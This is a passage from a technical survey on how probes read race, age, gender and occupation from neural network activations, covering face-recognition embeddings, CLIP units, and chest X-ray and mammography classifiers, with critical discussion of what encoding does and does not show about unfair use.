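A single probe for 126 groups is correct only when it gets race, age and gender all right. Suppose three separate probes classified race correctly for 60% of new photographs, age for 50% and gender for 85%, all well above chance (14%, 11% and 50%). If their errors were independent, all three would be right for only 25.5% of the photographs (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.85). An auditor who saw only this figure might conclude that the network encodes the labels poorly.

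The combined probe also has more weights to learn and fewer photographs of each group to learn them from. At the last residual block it needs 12.6 million weights, compared with a total of 1.8 million for separate probes with 7, 9 and 2 outputs. It has at most 115 photographs of white women in their twenties to learn from. A separate gender probe could use up to 7,245 photographs of women, and a race probe up to 2,070 of each race. In principle, the combined probe could build its weights for a group by adding weights for "white", "twenties" and "female", but nothing in its training encourages this.

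Age brackets make the task even harder, because the correct answer changes between 29 and 30 even though a face barely does. Krug and Stober noticed that classifiers often mistakenly put a face in the next age bracket, and called such errors understandable.

However, keeping the combinations can reveal differences that an average would hide. If a network distinguishes women from men only among adults, the overall accuracy of a single gender probe would not show this. The simplest remedy is to train a probe for one label on all the photographs and report its accuracy separately for each combination of the other labels. Krug and Stober suggest something similar for future work, analysing race within each age group and gender.

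### Which differences stand out

Krug and Stober also examined the probes' most common mistakes. In VGG16, the probe placed 15.65% of Indian men in their sixties in the group of Indian men over 70. None of the ten most common mistakes in ResNet-50 involved gender. In five of the ten most common mistakes in Inception V3, the probe chose the group "Latino_Hispanic, 40–49, Male". They suggest this may be because the group lies near the average of several similar ones.

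These lists are weak evidence because they count mistakes on training photographs, and the counts are very small. ResNet-50's highest error rate, 4.35%, is five mistakes in 115 photographs.

The group averages are more informative. Krug and Stober computed an activation profile for each group from up to 640 photographs and drew the profiles as coloured maps. In all three networks, age made the clearest difference. The profiles changed gradually with age, and the youngest and oldest groups (under 3 and over 70) stood out most. Krug and Stober suspect that the networks respond to wrinkles and to the round faces and large eyes of infants.

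Differences between races were weaker and depended on the other labels. In VGG16, activations for men in their thirties were very similar across races, while those for men in their sixties differed more. Gender made little difference in VGG16. In the other two networks, it made a difference mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when, as Krug and Stober point out, hairstyles, make-up and facial hair are more common signs of gender.

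Some of the distinctness of the oldest groups could be noise. FairFace has only 842 photographs of people over 70, or about 60 for each of the 14 groups, and an average over 60 photographs varies about 3.3 times as much as one over 640. But noise would not produce a gradual change across the age brackets, so the finding about age is probably sound. The finding about gender is less certain, because two averages that look alike on a coloured map could still differ enough for a probe to tell girls from boys. Testing a gender probe on each age bracket would show whether they do.

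### Networks trained to recognise faces

Faces appear only incidentally in ImageNet, but face-recognition networks are trained only on faces. Developers train such a network to tell thousands of people apart, then remove its final layer and compare new faces using the activations of the last remaining layer, known as an embedding or face template. The network receives no gender labels, but gender is useful for telling people apart because it rarely differs between photographs of the same person.

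In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained six ResNet-50 networks to recognise faces and tested them for the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA. For each attribute they used 2,048 training photographs, half of which showed the attribute. They reduced each layer's activations to eight weighted sums chosen to predict the attribute and fitted a classifier with a curved boundary to those eight numbers. They repeated the test with single feature maps and with single neurons (one position in one feature map). For comparison, they retrained the networks to predict the attributes directly.

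| What predicts the attribute | Male | Eyeglasses | Smiling | Narrow eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network retrained for attributes | 98.2% | 99.5% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Best whole layer | 97.7% | 98.3% | 90.4% | 71.3% |
| Best feature map | 96.4% | 96.7% | 87.9% | 72.4% |
| Best single neuron | 96.2% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.2% |

Gender was thus almost as easy to read from a network trained only to identify people as from one trained to predict gender. Diniz and Schwartz measured the accuracies on photographs they had not used to choose the best layer or neuron, so searching through many candidates did not inflate the accuracies.

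They conclude that the information is concentrated in a few neurons. The table shows that one neuron can be enough to predict gender, but others may carry the same information. The last column also shows that a probe's score can understate the information in a layer. The best single neuron predicted "narrow eyes" better than the best whole layer did, even though a layer contains all of its neurons. The layer's lower score must therefore come partly from how they fitted the classifier.

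Krug and Stober also tested a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and its groups were hard to recognise in new photographs. Gender was much easier to read in the face-trained network that Diniz and Schwartz tested, but face training may not be the reason, because Diniz and Schwartz asked a yes-or-no question and had far more examples for each answer. A fair comparison would run the same probe on both networks, using the same photographs.

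### How identity training changes the activations

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, came closer to such a comparison by following two networks from their ImageNet weights through 200,000 or so steps of face training. They measured how much the activations reveal about identity, age, sex and yaw (how far the head is turned to the side). Their measure, expressivity, estimates mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A second network T receives the activations **a** of a photograph and a value y of the attribute, and they train it to maximise

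average of T(**a**, y) − ln(average of e^T(**a**, y′)).

The first average uses the correct value for each photograph, and the second uses a value y′ drawn at random from the dataset. If the activations contain no information about the attribute, T cannot distinguish correct pairs from random ones, and its best possible score is zero.

In the last layer, the expressivity of age, sex and yaw peaked early in face training, within about 25,000 steps for one network and 40,000 for the other. The expressivity of yaw then fell rapidly, while that of sex and age fell only slightly. This makes sense for a network that has to recognise the same person from different angles. The starting values, which come from the ImageNet networks, aren't strictly comparable with the later ones because those networks produced 2,048 or 1,536 numbers per photograph and the face networks produced 512.

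Depth had a similar effect in the trained networks. Sex and yaw had their lowest expressivity in the final layer, where identity and age were high. Diniz and Schwartz found that most attributes were already readable after the first few layers. Accuracy changed little after that for most attributes, but it fell with depth for those that vary between photographs of one person, such as blur or a slightly open mouth.

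Dhar and colleagues infer that age matters most for recognising identity, followed by sex and then yaw. The measurements don't support this inference, because expressivity, like a probe's accuracy, measures only what the activations encode. Dhar and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt the high value for age. Most photographs of each person come from a short period, so a network that recognises the person can largely infer the age as well. Another network had estimated the ages from the faces' appearance. Age also has more possible values than sex, so the activations can carry more information about it, much as ethnicity could reach a higher relative entropy than gender on d'Aquin's maps.

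Expressivity can drop without a linear probe doing much worse. Between the last pooling layer and the final layer of one network, the expressivity of yaw fell from 1.23 to 0.59, but the error of a linear prediction of yaw rose only from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. A linear prediction of age from the final layer was off by 8.11 years, compared with 6.44 years for d'Aquin's purpose-built age estimator on other photographs.

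### The same networks on two face datasets

*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), a larger survey of finished embeddings, tested for 113 attributes, 40 from CelebA and 73 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a smaller collection of about 13,000 photographs. The embeddings came from two popular face-recognition networks, FaceNet (128 numbers per embedding) and ArcFace (512). The probe was a neural network with hidden layers, tested on people absent from its training set. The accuracies give equal weight to faces with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50%.

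| Label | FaceNet, CelebA | ArcFace, CelebA | FaceNet, LFW | ArcFace, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Young (CelebA) or youth (LFW) | 85.5% | 83.6% | 79.9% | 70.5% |
| Senior | not labelled | not labelled | 99.6% | 83.9% |
| White | not labelled | not labelled | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Asian | not labelled | not labelled | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | not labelled | not labelled | 95.3% | 63.2% |
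| Indian | not labelled | not labelled | 85.2% | 50.2% |

The race figures for ArcFace in the last column are likely to be too low. Terhörst and colleagues think this is partly because LFW has less training data and partly because the patterns in ArcFace's embedding are more complex. They expect more data would improve the results. On CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs, gender can be predicted almost perfectly from the same embedding. The 50.2% for "Indian" is therefore not evidence that this label can't be predicted from the embedding.

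Keeping only the half of the predictions about which the probe was most confident lowered accuracy for "Black" with ArcFace on LFW from 63.2% to 53.6%. This filtering should normally raise accuracy, but the probe may have been most confident when it simply chose the more common answer.

The figures for FaceNet on LFW may be too high for ordinary faces. LFW's labels are scores, and Terhörst and colleagues removed 51.7% of them to keep the clearer cases, which are presumably also easier for a probe. On CelebA, gender correlates with make-up, lipstick and earrings, which a probe can also predict from the embeddings (92.8% for lipstick with FaceNet). Some of the accuracy for "male" could therefore come from detecting these attributes. The privacy risk remains, since a person's gender can still be predicted from the stored template.

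Hairstyles, hair colour, beards and accessories were generally easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth. Terhörst and colleagues found this surprising, because a good face-recognition system should ignore a change of glasses or haircut. Diniz and Schwartz suggest an explanation for accessories. If each person tends to wear the same kind of thing in the training photographs, a hat or a pair of glasses helps the network recognise them.

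### Units for people and regions in CLIP

CLIP learned from internet pictures and their captions, which often say who is in a picture and where it was taken. Recognising gender, age and nationality is therefore more directly useful in its training than in ImageNet classification. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP networks. For each unit, they looked at the pictures that activated it most, artificial pictures optimised to activate it, and its response to pictures of English words.

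"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found units in CLIP for gender, age and facial features such as moustaches. The gender units responded both to people presenting as that gender and to concepts associated with it. Ethnicity tended to appear in units for geographical regions, which ranged from a hemisphere to a single city. These units also responded to other content from the region. A label such as "East Asian" in FairFace may therefore have no exact counterpart among CLIP's units, although a probe could still read it from a combination of them. An earlier version of CLIP, trained to write the text that accompanies an image instead of matching the two, had fairly similar units. This suggests that the units depend more on pairing images with text than on the exact training task.

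Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself. To check the name of a unit they called "Donald Trump", they labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. Among pictures that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. At lower levels, the unit also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A gender unit would need the same kind of check before anyone could treat its activation as a measure of gender.

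*Multimodal neurons*, a summary of this work by CLIP's developer, OpenAI, lists some disturbing associations. A "Middle East" unit was also associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit responded to Latin America, and one unit responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues note that a unit for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a network prejudiced, though later layers could use it in a biased way. An experiment with the "finance" unit, which responds to piggy banks, shows how one might test this. The researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, which made CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank, though the dollar signs may have changed other units too.

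### From units to sparse autoencoders

Examining one unit at a time can miss a label that the network encodes. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no unit for the city. They suspected that the information lay along a direction in the activation space or in some more complicated arrangement. Any demographic label for which nobody finds a unit could be encoded in the same way.

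Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector **a** as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection:

**a** ≈ **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + z_M**d**_M.

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d**_j is a learned direction, and z_j ≥ 0 measures how strongly that direction is present in the picture. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalising large values of z_j, so most z_j are zero for any one picture. The number of directions M is usually much larger than the number of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and people name them afterwards, whereas SPLiCE uses vectors for concepts chosen in advance.

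To connect a direction with a demographic label, a researcher has to compare z_j with labelled faces, because the pictures that activate it most are not enough. Suppose a direction is active in 2% of photographs and 95% of the people in those are women. Its strongest examples would suggest the name "woman". But if half of all the photographs show women, the direction is active in only 3.8% of the photographs of women, and it may represent something narrower, such as brides. The network's information about gender could be spread over dozens of such directions, so failing to find a single "female" direction would not show that the network encodes gender poorly.

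With a collection this large, some directions can also seem accurate by chance. If 16,384 directions each did no better than a coin flip on a test set of 100 faces, half of them women, about 29 would still classify at least 65 faces correctly. Anyone who picks the best direction for "female" therefore has to measure its accuracy again on faces that were not used to choose it.

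## Race, sex and age in classifiers of medical images

In most collections of face photographs, someone assigned the race, age or gender labels by looking at the pictures, so a probe can do well by detecting the visual cues that person used. Hospitals, by contrast, record a patient's age and sex, and often the race the patient reported. Chest X-rays also don't show hairstyle or make-up. Researchers can check a medical classifier for harm by comparing its predictions with the diagnoses and counting how often in each group it labels sick patients as healthy.

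Many of these studies use two large American collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston. Software extracted their diagnosis labels from radiologists' reports, so if doctors overlooked a disease more often in one group, the labels contain the same error. The race categories are also rough. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that CheXpert's labels count Hispanic patients in the other groups.

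### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from images. They then tried to predict race from other information that might explain the result. The chest X-ray figures here are for recognising Black patients.

| Information used | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, tested on the same collection | 0.94–0.99 |
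| Chest X-ray, tested on another collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

Neither build nor disease comes close to explaining how well the networks recognise race. They did about as well on patients without any finding, and on X-rays from which the researchers had removed the brightest areas, such as bone. In most cases one ninth of the picture was enough. Race remained predictable even after a filter had removed so much of the coarse structure that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray. However, a network trained on data in which the races had the same distribution of diseases reached an AUROC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the table suggests, or the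 network may have scored lower because its balanced training set was smaller.

Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features the networks relied on. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible.

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, and a network trained to detect disease might not retain the same information. Gichoya and colleagues therefore probed disease classifiers too, and could predict race from the classifiers' activations even when race and disease were poorly correlated. They concluded that race could influence the decisions of such classifiers, and wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". They inferred this use of race from their own results and disparities that other researchers had reported, and did not themselves measure differences in accuracy between races.

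### A new output layer on a frozen network

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether that inference holds in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights, and replaced the output layer with a new one trained to predict race from the same penultimate-layer activations. They call this linear probe a "supervised prediction layer information test", or SPLIT.

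The researchers used 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert and 183,207 X-rays of 43,209 patients from MIMIC-CXR. They kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same part of the data so that no probe could score higher by recognising individual patients. Their main network, a DenseNet-121, has 1,024 activations in its penultimate layer and gives scores for 14 labels. They probed this network and three others for race: one trained to detect disease using only White patients, one trained on ImageNet and never on X-rays, and one with random weights.

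| Network under the probe (CheXpert) | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

All four networks encode race. But the first network's score is not evidence that it learned about race while learning about disease, because the ImageNet network, which was trained on everyday photographs, scores equally well. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for the main network, a network trained only on male patients, and the ImageNet network.

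Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate how a network can encode a label without using it. The colour, orange or blue, depends on the sum of two activations, a₁ + a₂, and the shape, cross or circle, depends on their difference, a₁ − a₂. An output layer can therefore read either one from the same activations without using the other. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a label. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

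The claim that it catches every case is reasonable for the penultimate layer. The disease output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so if the average output differs between races, the output is already a crude linear probe for race. This may not hold for earlier layers, because the layers after them are non-linear.

### Error rates on resampled test sets

Glocker and colleagues also checked whether the disease classifier performed differently across the groups. They set each output's threshold so that 20% of all patients without the label wrongly received it, then measured this error rate in each group. For the label "no finding", the error means declaring a sick patient healthy. This happened to 23% of the Black patients with a finding in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

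A gap like this can arise even if the classifier doesn't use race. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than the others, and disease rates also differ between the groups. To correct for this, the researchers resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same rate of each disease.

| CheXpert result | White | Asian | Black |
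|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly given "no finding", original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrongly given "no finding", resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusions detected, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Pleural effusions detected, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |

The gap for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and shrank to about one percentage point on MIMIC-CXR. Networks had much the same gaps whether they were tested on the collection they were trained on or on the other one, which also suggests that the make-up of the test patients caused the gaps.

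The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. Part of it reflects a different balance between missed cases and false alarms, since Black patients also received fewer false alarms. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.85 for Black patients on the resampled CheXpert set, compared with 0.87 for White and 0.88 for Asian patients. So the classifier was somewhat worse at detecting effusions in Black patients, and the cause can't be identified by resampling.

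### Combined training and inspection of the features

The researchers also trained a network on disease, sex and race together, with separate output layers on the same activations. The disease scores hardly changed, with an overall AUROC of 0.86 for both "no finding" and effusion on CheXpert, compared with 0.87 before. If race helped to detect disease, the scores might have been expected to improve.

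One objection is that the ordinary disease network may already have had all the information about race that it could use. Glocker and colleagues reply that, if so, a probe on that network should predict race about as well as the combined network does. The probe's AUROC was about 0.17 lower on average for race and about 0.07 lower for sex. This reply is only partly convincing, because a network could use a rough signal of race without having the best possible one.

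They then applied principal component analysis to the activations to find the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. They plotted 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group. In the combined network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. In the ordinary network, the first direction mainly reflected disease, and the plots showed no pattern for race or sex, though young patients clustered near "no finding".

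Statistical tests detected more differences than the plots did. The ordinary network's scores for effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients, even though the test set was balanced for age and disease. Its scores for "no finding" differed between Asian patients and both other groups. Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that the network uses race, but say that weak associations may exist.

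The plots are weak evidence. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), similar plots showed no clear separation between groups, yet probes predicted sex and age better than chance from every network tested. For race, the result depended on the probe. Predictions based on the most similar patients were barely better than chance for almost all the networks, a linear probe failed for some, and a probe with a hidden layer succeeded. Computing the derivative **w**_k · **v**, where **v** is a race probe's direction and **w**_k is the effusion output's weights, would be a more direct check on Glocker and colleagues' network.

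### Mammography networks trained on one race

In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) applied the frozen-network test to breast density, which radiologists grade in four classes from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Density varies with race. In their test set, 73% of the examinations of Asian women fell in the two densest classes, compared with 52% for White women and 41% for Black women, so a network could use race to improve its density predictions.

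The researchers trained one network on Black women only, one on White women only and one on both. None was trained on Asian women. The race probes had to distinguish Black women from White women.

| Women in the training data | AUROC of race probe | Density accuracy, Black | Density accuracy, White | Density accuracy, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black only | 0.81 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| White only | 0.83 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
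| Both | 0.79 | 81.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

A network trained on a single race cannot learn that density differs between races. Yet race was slightly easier to read from the two single-race networks than from the mixed one. A network trained directly on race reached 0.95, so the images contained more information about race than could easily be read from any of the density networks.

Khara and colleagues are more confident that the density networks don't use race because of these results and the similar accuracy across races. The probe results support only the narrower claim that training on both races did not make race easier to detect. The mixed network's output layer could still give weight to race-related features that all three networks share. Accuracy could also be equal while the errors depended on race, if a network rated White women's breasts too dense as often as it rated Black women's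 not dense enough. Comparing the direction of the errors in each group would show whether this happens.

### Varying how much age a network encodes

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers' use of age, which is harder to judge than their use of race because age affects the risk of many diseases. They count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance.

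They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health to detect effusion, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) or any abnormality. Linear probes on the frozen networks estimated age with average errors of 11.9, 11.3 and 11.4 years, respectively. Guessing the average age for every patient gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly on age reached 6.4 years. The probes achieved about a quarter to a third of the directly trained network's improvement over guessing.

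The disease classifiers also performed differently at different ages. To measure this, Brown and colleagues fitted a logistic curve relating age to the chance of a positive answer among patients with the disease, and another among patients without it. Their measure of unfairness, called separation, is the average steepness of the two curves:

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2,

where β₁ and β₀ are the changes in the log-odds of a positive answer per year of age. A separation of 0.01 changes the odds by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5%, per decade. The networks had values between 0.01 and 0.02.

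Age was therefore encoded, and performance varied with age, but the one need not have caused the other. To find out, the researchers gave the network an additional output for age and changed how strongly its errors influenced the shared layers. With θ for the weights of those layers, each training step is

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age),

where η is the step size and each L measures the errors on one task. A positive λ makes the shared layers represent age more clearly. A negative λ pushes them to discard age, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary disease network. They tried 25 values of λ with five training runs each, which made 125 networks. After training, they froze each network, fitted a new age probe and measured separation. If the network uses age as a shortcut, separation should rise and fall with the amount of age encoded.

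They ran this test on the original data for effusion and on two altered versions. To make the biased version, they removed mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they roughly matched the ages of patients with and without effusion.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC for effusion | Correlation of the probe's age error with separation |
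|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks from which age was harder to read were fairer. The correlation was strong where age was a good clue to the disease and absent otherwise. The amount of age information alone predicted very little about fairness. Among networks with similar probe errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 with balanced training data and 0.0384 with biased data. Over a decade of age, these values correspond to performance differences of 1.6% and 47%.

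Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut when they applied the same test to race and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47, and some of the fairer ones detected the condition as well as the original network. They found no shortcut for acne in a skin-disease classifier. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and separation was between 0.058 and 0.076. But changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on separation. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients.

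The contrast between acne and effusion is not clear-cut. The correlation for acne was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for effusion in the original data, and the two happen to fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance. Changing λ can also affect how well a network detects disease. On the original data, the fairer networks with less age information were also worse at detecting effusion, and a network that gave every patient the same answer would have a separation of zero. Brown and colleagues limited this problem by excluding networks with an AUROC below 0.8. The results on biased and balanced data are much stronger evidence, because the researchers knew in advance where a shortcut should appear and they detected it there.

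### Encoding and fairness in new hospitals

A classifier that is fair at the hospital that supplied its training data may be unfair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, with different tasks, training methods and settings, and tested them on five other collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They used a linear probe on each frozen network to measure how strongly it encoded demographic attributes. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the network classified sick patients as healthy.

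On MIMIC-CXR itself, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to be less fair. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (air around the lung). Yang and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it. The correlations alone don't justify the conclusion, because the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that makes a network encode more of everything could also change its errors for another reason.

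The methods used to reduce the gaps provide better evidence. One trains the network to discard the attribute, much as a negative λ does. On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cardiomegaly cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. This method closed the gap at a similar AUROC. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in their error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so a predicted probability of 70% was less likely to mean the same thing in both groups.

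Accuracy carried over well to the other collections, but fairness often did not. For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's fairness on MIMIC-CXR and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one. A network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had no significant gap between the sexes on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of wrongly declaring patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

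Developers normally have to choose a network before knowing how it will perform in a new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing with only the home data, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. On average, the network that encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps in the new collections than the network with the smallest gap at home. Training networks to discard the attribute also worked better than ordinary training. A probe's score can therefore be a useful warning even when it doesn't reveal what a particular network uses. Encoding less about the attribute may help because the attribute's link to disease varies between hospitals, and a network with less information about the attribute would be less affected by that variation.

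### Foundation models and radiologists

Some developers now take a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on a very large collection, and adapt it to their own tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which started from CLIP's weights and learned from the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and their reports, without disease labels. On 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, they compared a linear probe on CheXzero with three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging.

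The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only slightly better than guessing on race. The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled X-rays while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The comparison also lacks a baseline. In Glocker and colleagues' test on CheXpert, the ImageNet network gave the same 0.78 for Black patients, so CheXzero may have learned nothing about race from X-rays. The reports used to train CheXzero could well have mentioned a patient's sex or age.

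On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, CheXzero had larger gaps between groups in missed disease than the radiologists did. Yang and colleagues write that the encoding of demographic information "might drive" these gaps. Their caution is warranted because they did not vary the encoding. They did state the patient's group in the text they gave the model, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. The model's answers evidently depend on a group named in the text, but this experiment does not show whether they also depend on demographic information the model could infer from the image.

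*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, a second 2023 paper by Glocker, Jones and colleagues, links the encoding of sex and race to unequal performance more firmly. The foundation model they studied was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, mostly from India, and outside researchers could obtain its activations but not change its weights. In the three principal directions of the activations that mainly captured disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or races showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for an ordinary network trained on CheXpert. Disease classifiers built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across patient groups. For effusion in Black patients, their combined measure of correct detections and false alarms was 10.7% to 11.6% below average.

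The paper concludes that bias in the features led to these disparities. That may be true, but the two networks differed in more than how strongly they encoded sex and race. One was frozen and the other was fully trained for the task, and the frozen one performed worse overall. A network whose features are poor for detecting effusion could perform especially badly on some groups without using race at all.

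### What the authors infer from encoding

Gichoya and colleagues treat the ability to recognise race as a serious risk for every medical classifier and doubt that anyone can remove it. Brown and colleagues, and Glocker and colleagues in their first paper, hold that finding a patient attribute encoded in a classifier is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 study, associate encoding with unfairness and consider it worth reducing.

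The last two positions conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same collection and found that more encoding went with larger gaps. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern when age and effusion were correlated in the training data, but no such pattern when the two were uncorrelated. They learned little from encoding only when they compared networks trained on different data. An auditor with a single network and probe score has the same problem, because they cannot tell which of Brown and colleagues' datasets the training data resembles without examining that data.

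The designs also answer different questions:

| Claim | Design that tests it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The images contain the label | Train a network on the label and test it on other collections | Gichoya and colleagues |
| Learning the disease made the label easier to read | Compare probes with those on ImageNet, random or single-group networks | Glocker and colleagues; Khara and colleagues |
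| Unequal errors come from the mix of patients | Resample the test set | Glocker and colleagues |
| Unfairness depends on how strongly networks encode the label | Vary the encoding and measure fairness | Brown and colleagues |
| Fairness will carry over to another hospital | Test on data from that hospital | Yang and colleagues |

Shortcut testing comes closest to showing that a classifier uses demographic information, but it involves 125 separately trained networks. A positive result therefore applies to a way of training networks on certain data. A hospital that wants to test a classifier it has bought would need to intervene on that classifier's activations. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports an attempt to do this with concept erasure on frozen chest X-ray models, but nonlinear probes could still recover some of the demographic information after erasure.

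A test can show that a classifier uses age or sex without showing whether it should. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a classifier that discards such information may become less accurate. Yang and colleagues (2024) suggest that a classifier should rely on an attribute only as much as the attribute affects the disease. They add that the effect of race may be indirect, for instance through a patient's economic circumstances, and may vary with place and time. The right amount of reliance could therefore differ between hospitals.

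## What a probe for an occupation detects

An occupation is a social role, so a photograph can show only signs of it, such as clothing, tools, the setting, and the kind of person who usually appears in pictures of that job. These signs don't always match the person's actual job, since a nurse takes off her scrubs at home and an actor may wear them for a part. Age is different because it changes the body and can leave traces in an X-ray.

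Programs that recognise occupations rely on signs such as clothing, background and the arrangement of people in a photograph. *What Do You Do?* (Shao, Li and Fu, 2013) combined visual attributes of the people with information about who appears together and how they are arranged. Earlier programs had used the background and the clothing of one person facing the camera. These signs are sensible ones for guessing someone's job, but a probe named "nurse" may detect any mixture of them.

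### Sorting pictures with a "CEO" vector

Kim and colleagues fitted a concept activation vector to ImageNet pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. They ranked each picture by the cosine similarity between its activations **a** and the vector **v**, which has length one:

cos(**a**, **v**) = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**a**‖.

The three pictures most similar to the CEO vector all showed pinstripes, which the paper relates to the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. When pictures of neckties were sorted with a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women. None of the sorted pictures had been used to fit the vectors.

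The pinstripes suggest that the "CEO" vector includes something about business clothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how common pinstripes were among the striped pictures. If one in ten showed pinstripes, three random picks would all be pinstripes about once in 1,000 tries, but if half did, once in eight. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting as a way to find biases in the example pictures, and it takes little effort. But sorting striped pictures only shows which stripes best match the vector, so it can't show whether the vector also points towards men or grey hair.

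They also used a lab-coat vector to sort pictures of doctors, bosses and CEOs, and a suit vector to sort head nurses, bosses and CEOs. Some pictures will always rank highest, even if none in the set shows the concept, so the top CEOs for "lab coat" may only look a little more like people in lab coats than the other CEOs do. These sorts also can't show what a "doctor" vector contains. That would require fitting a vector to doctors and using it to sort pictures of clothing.

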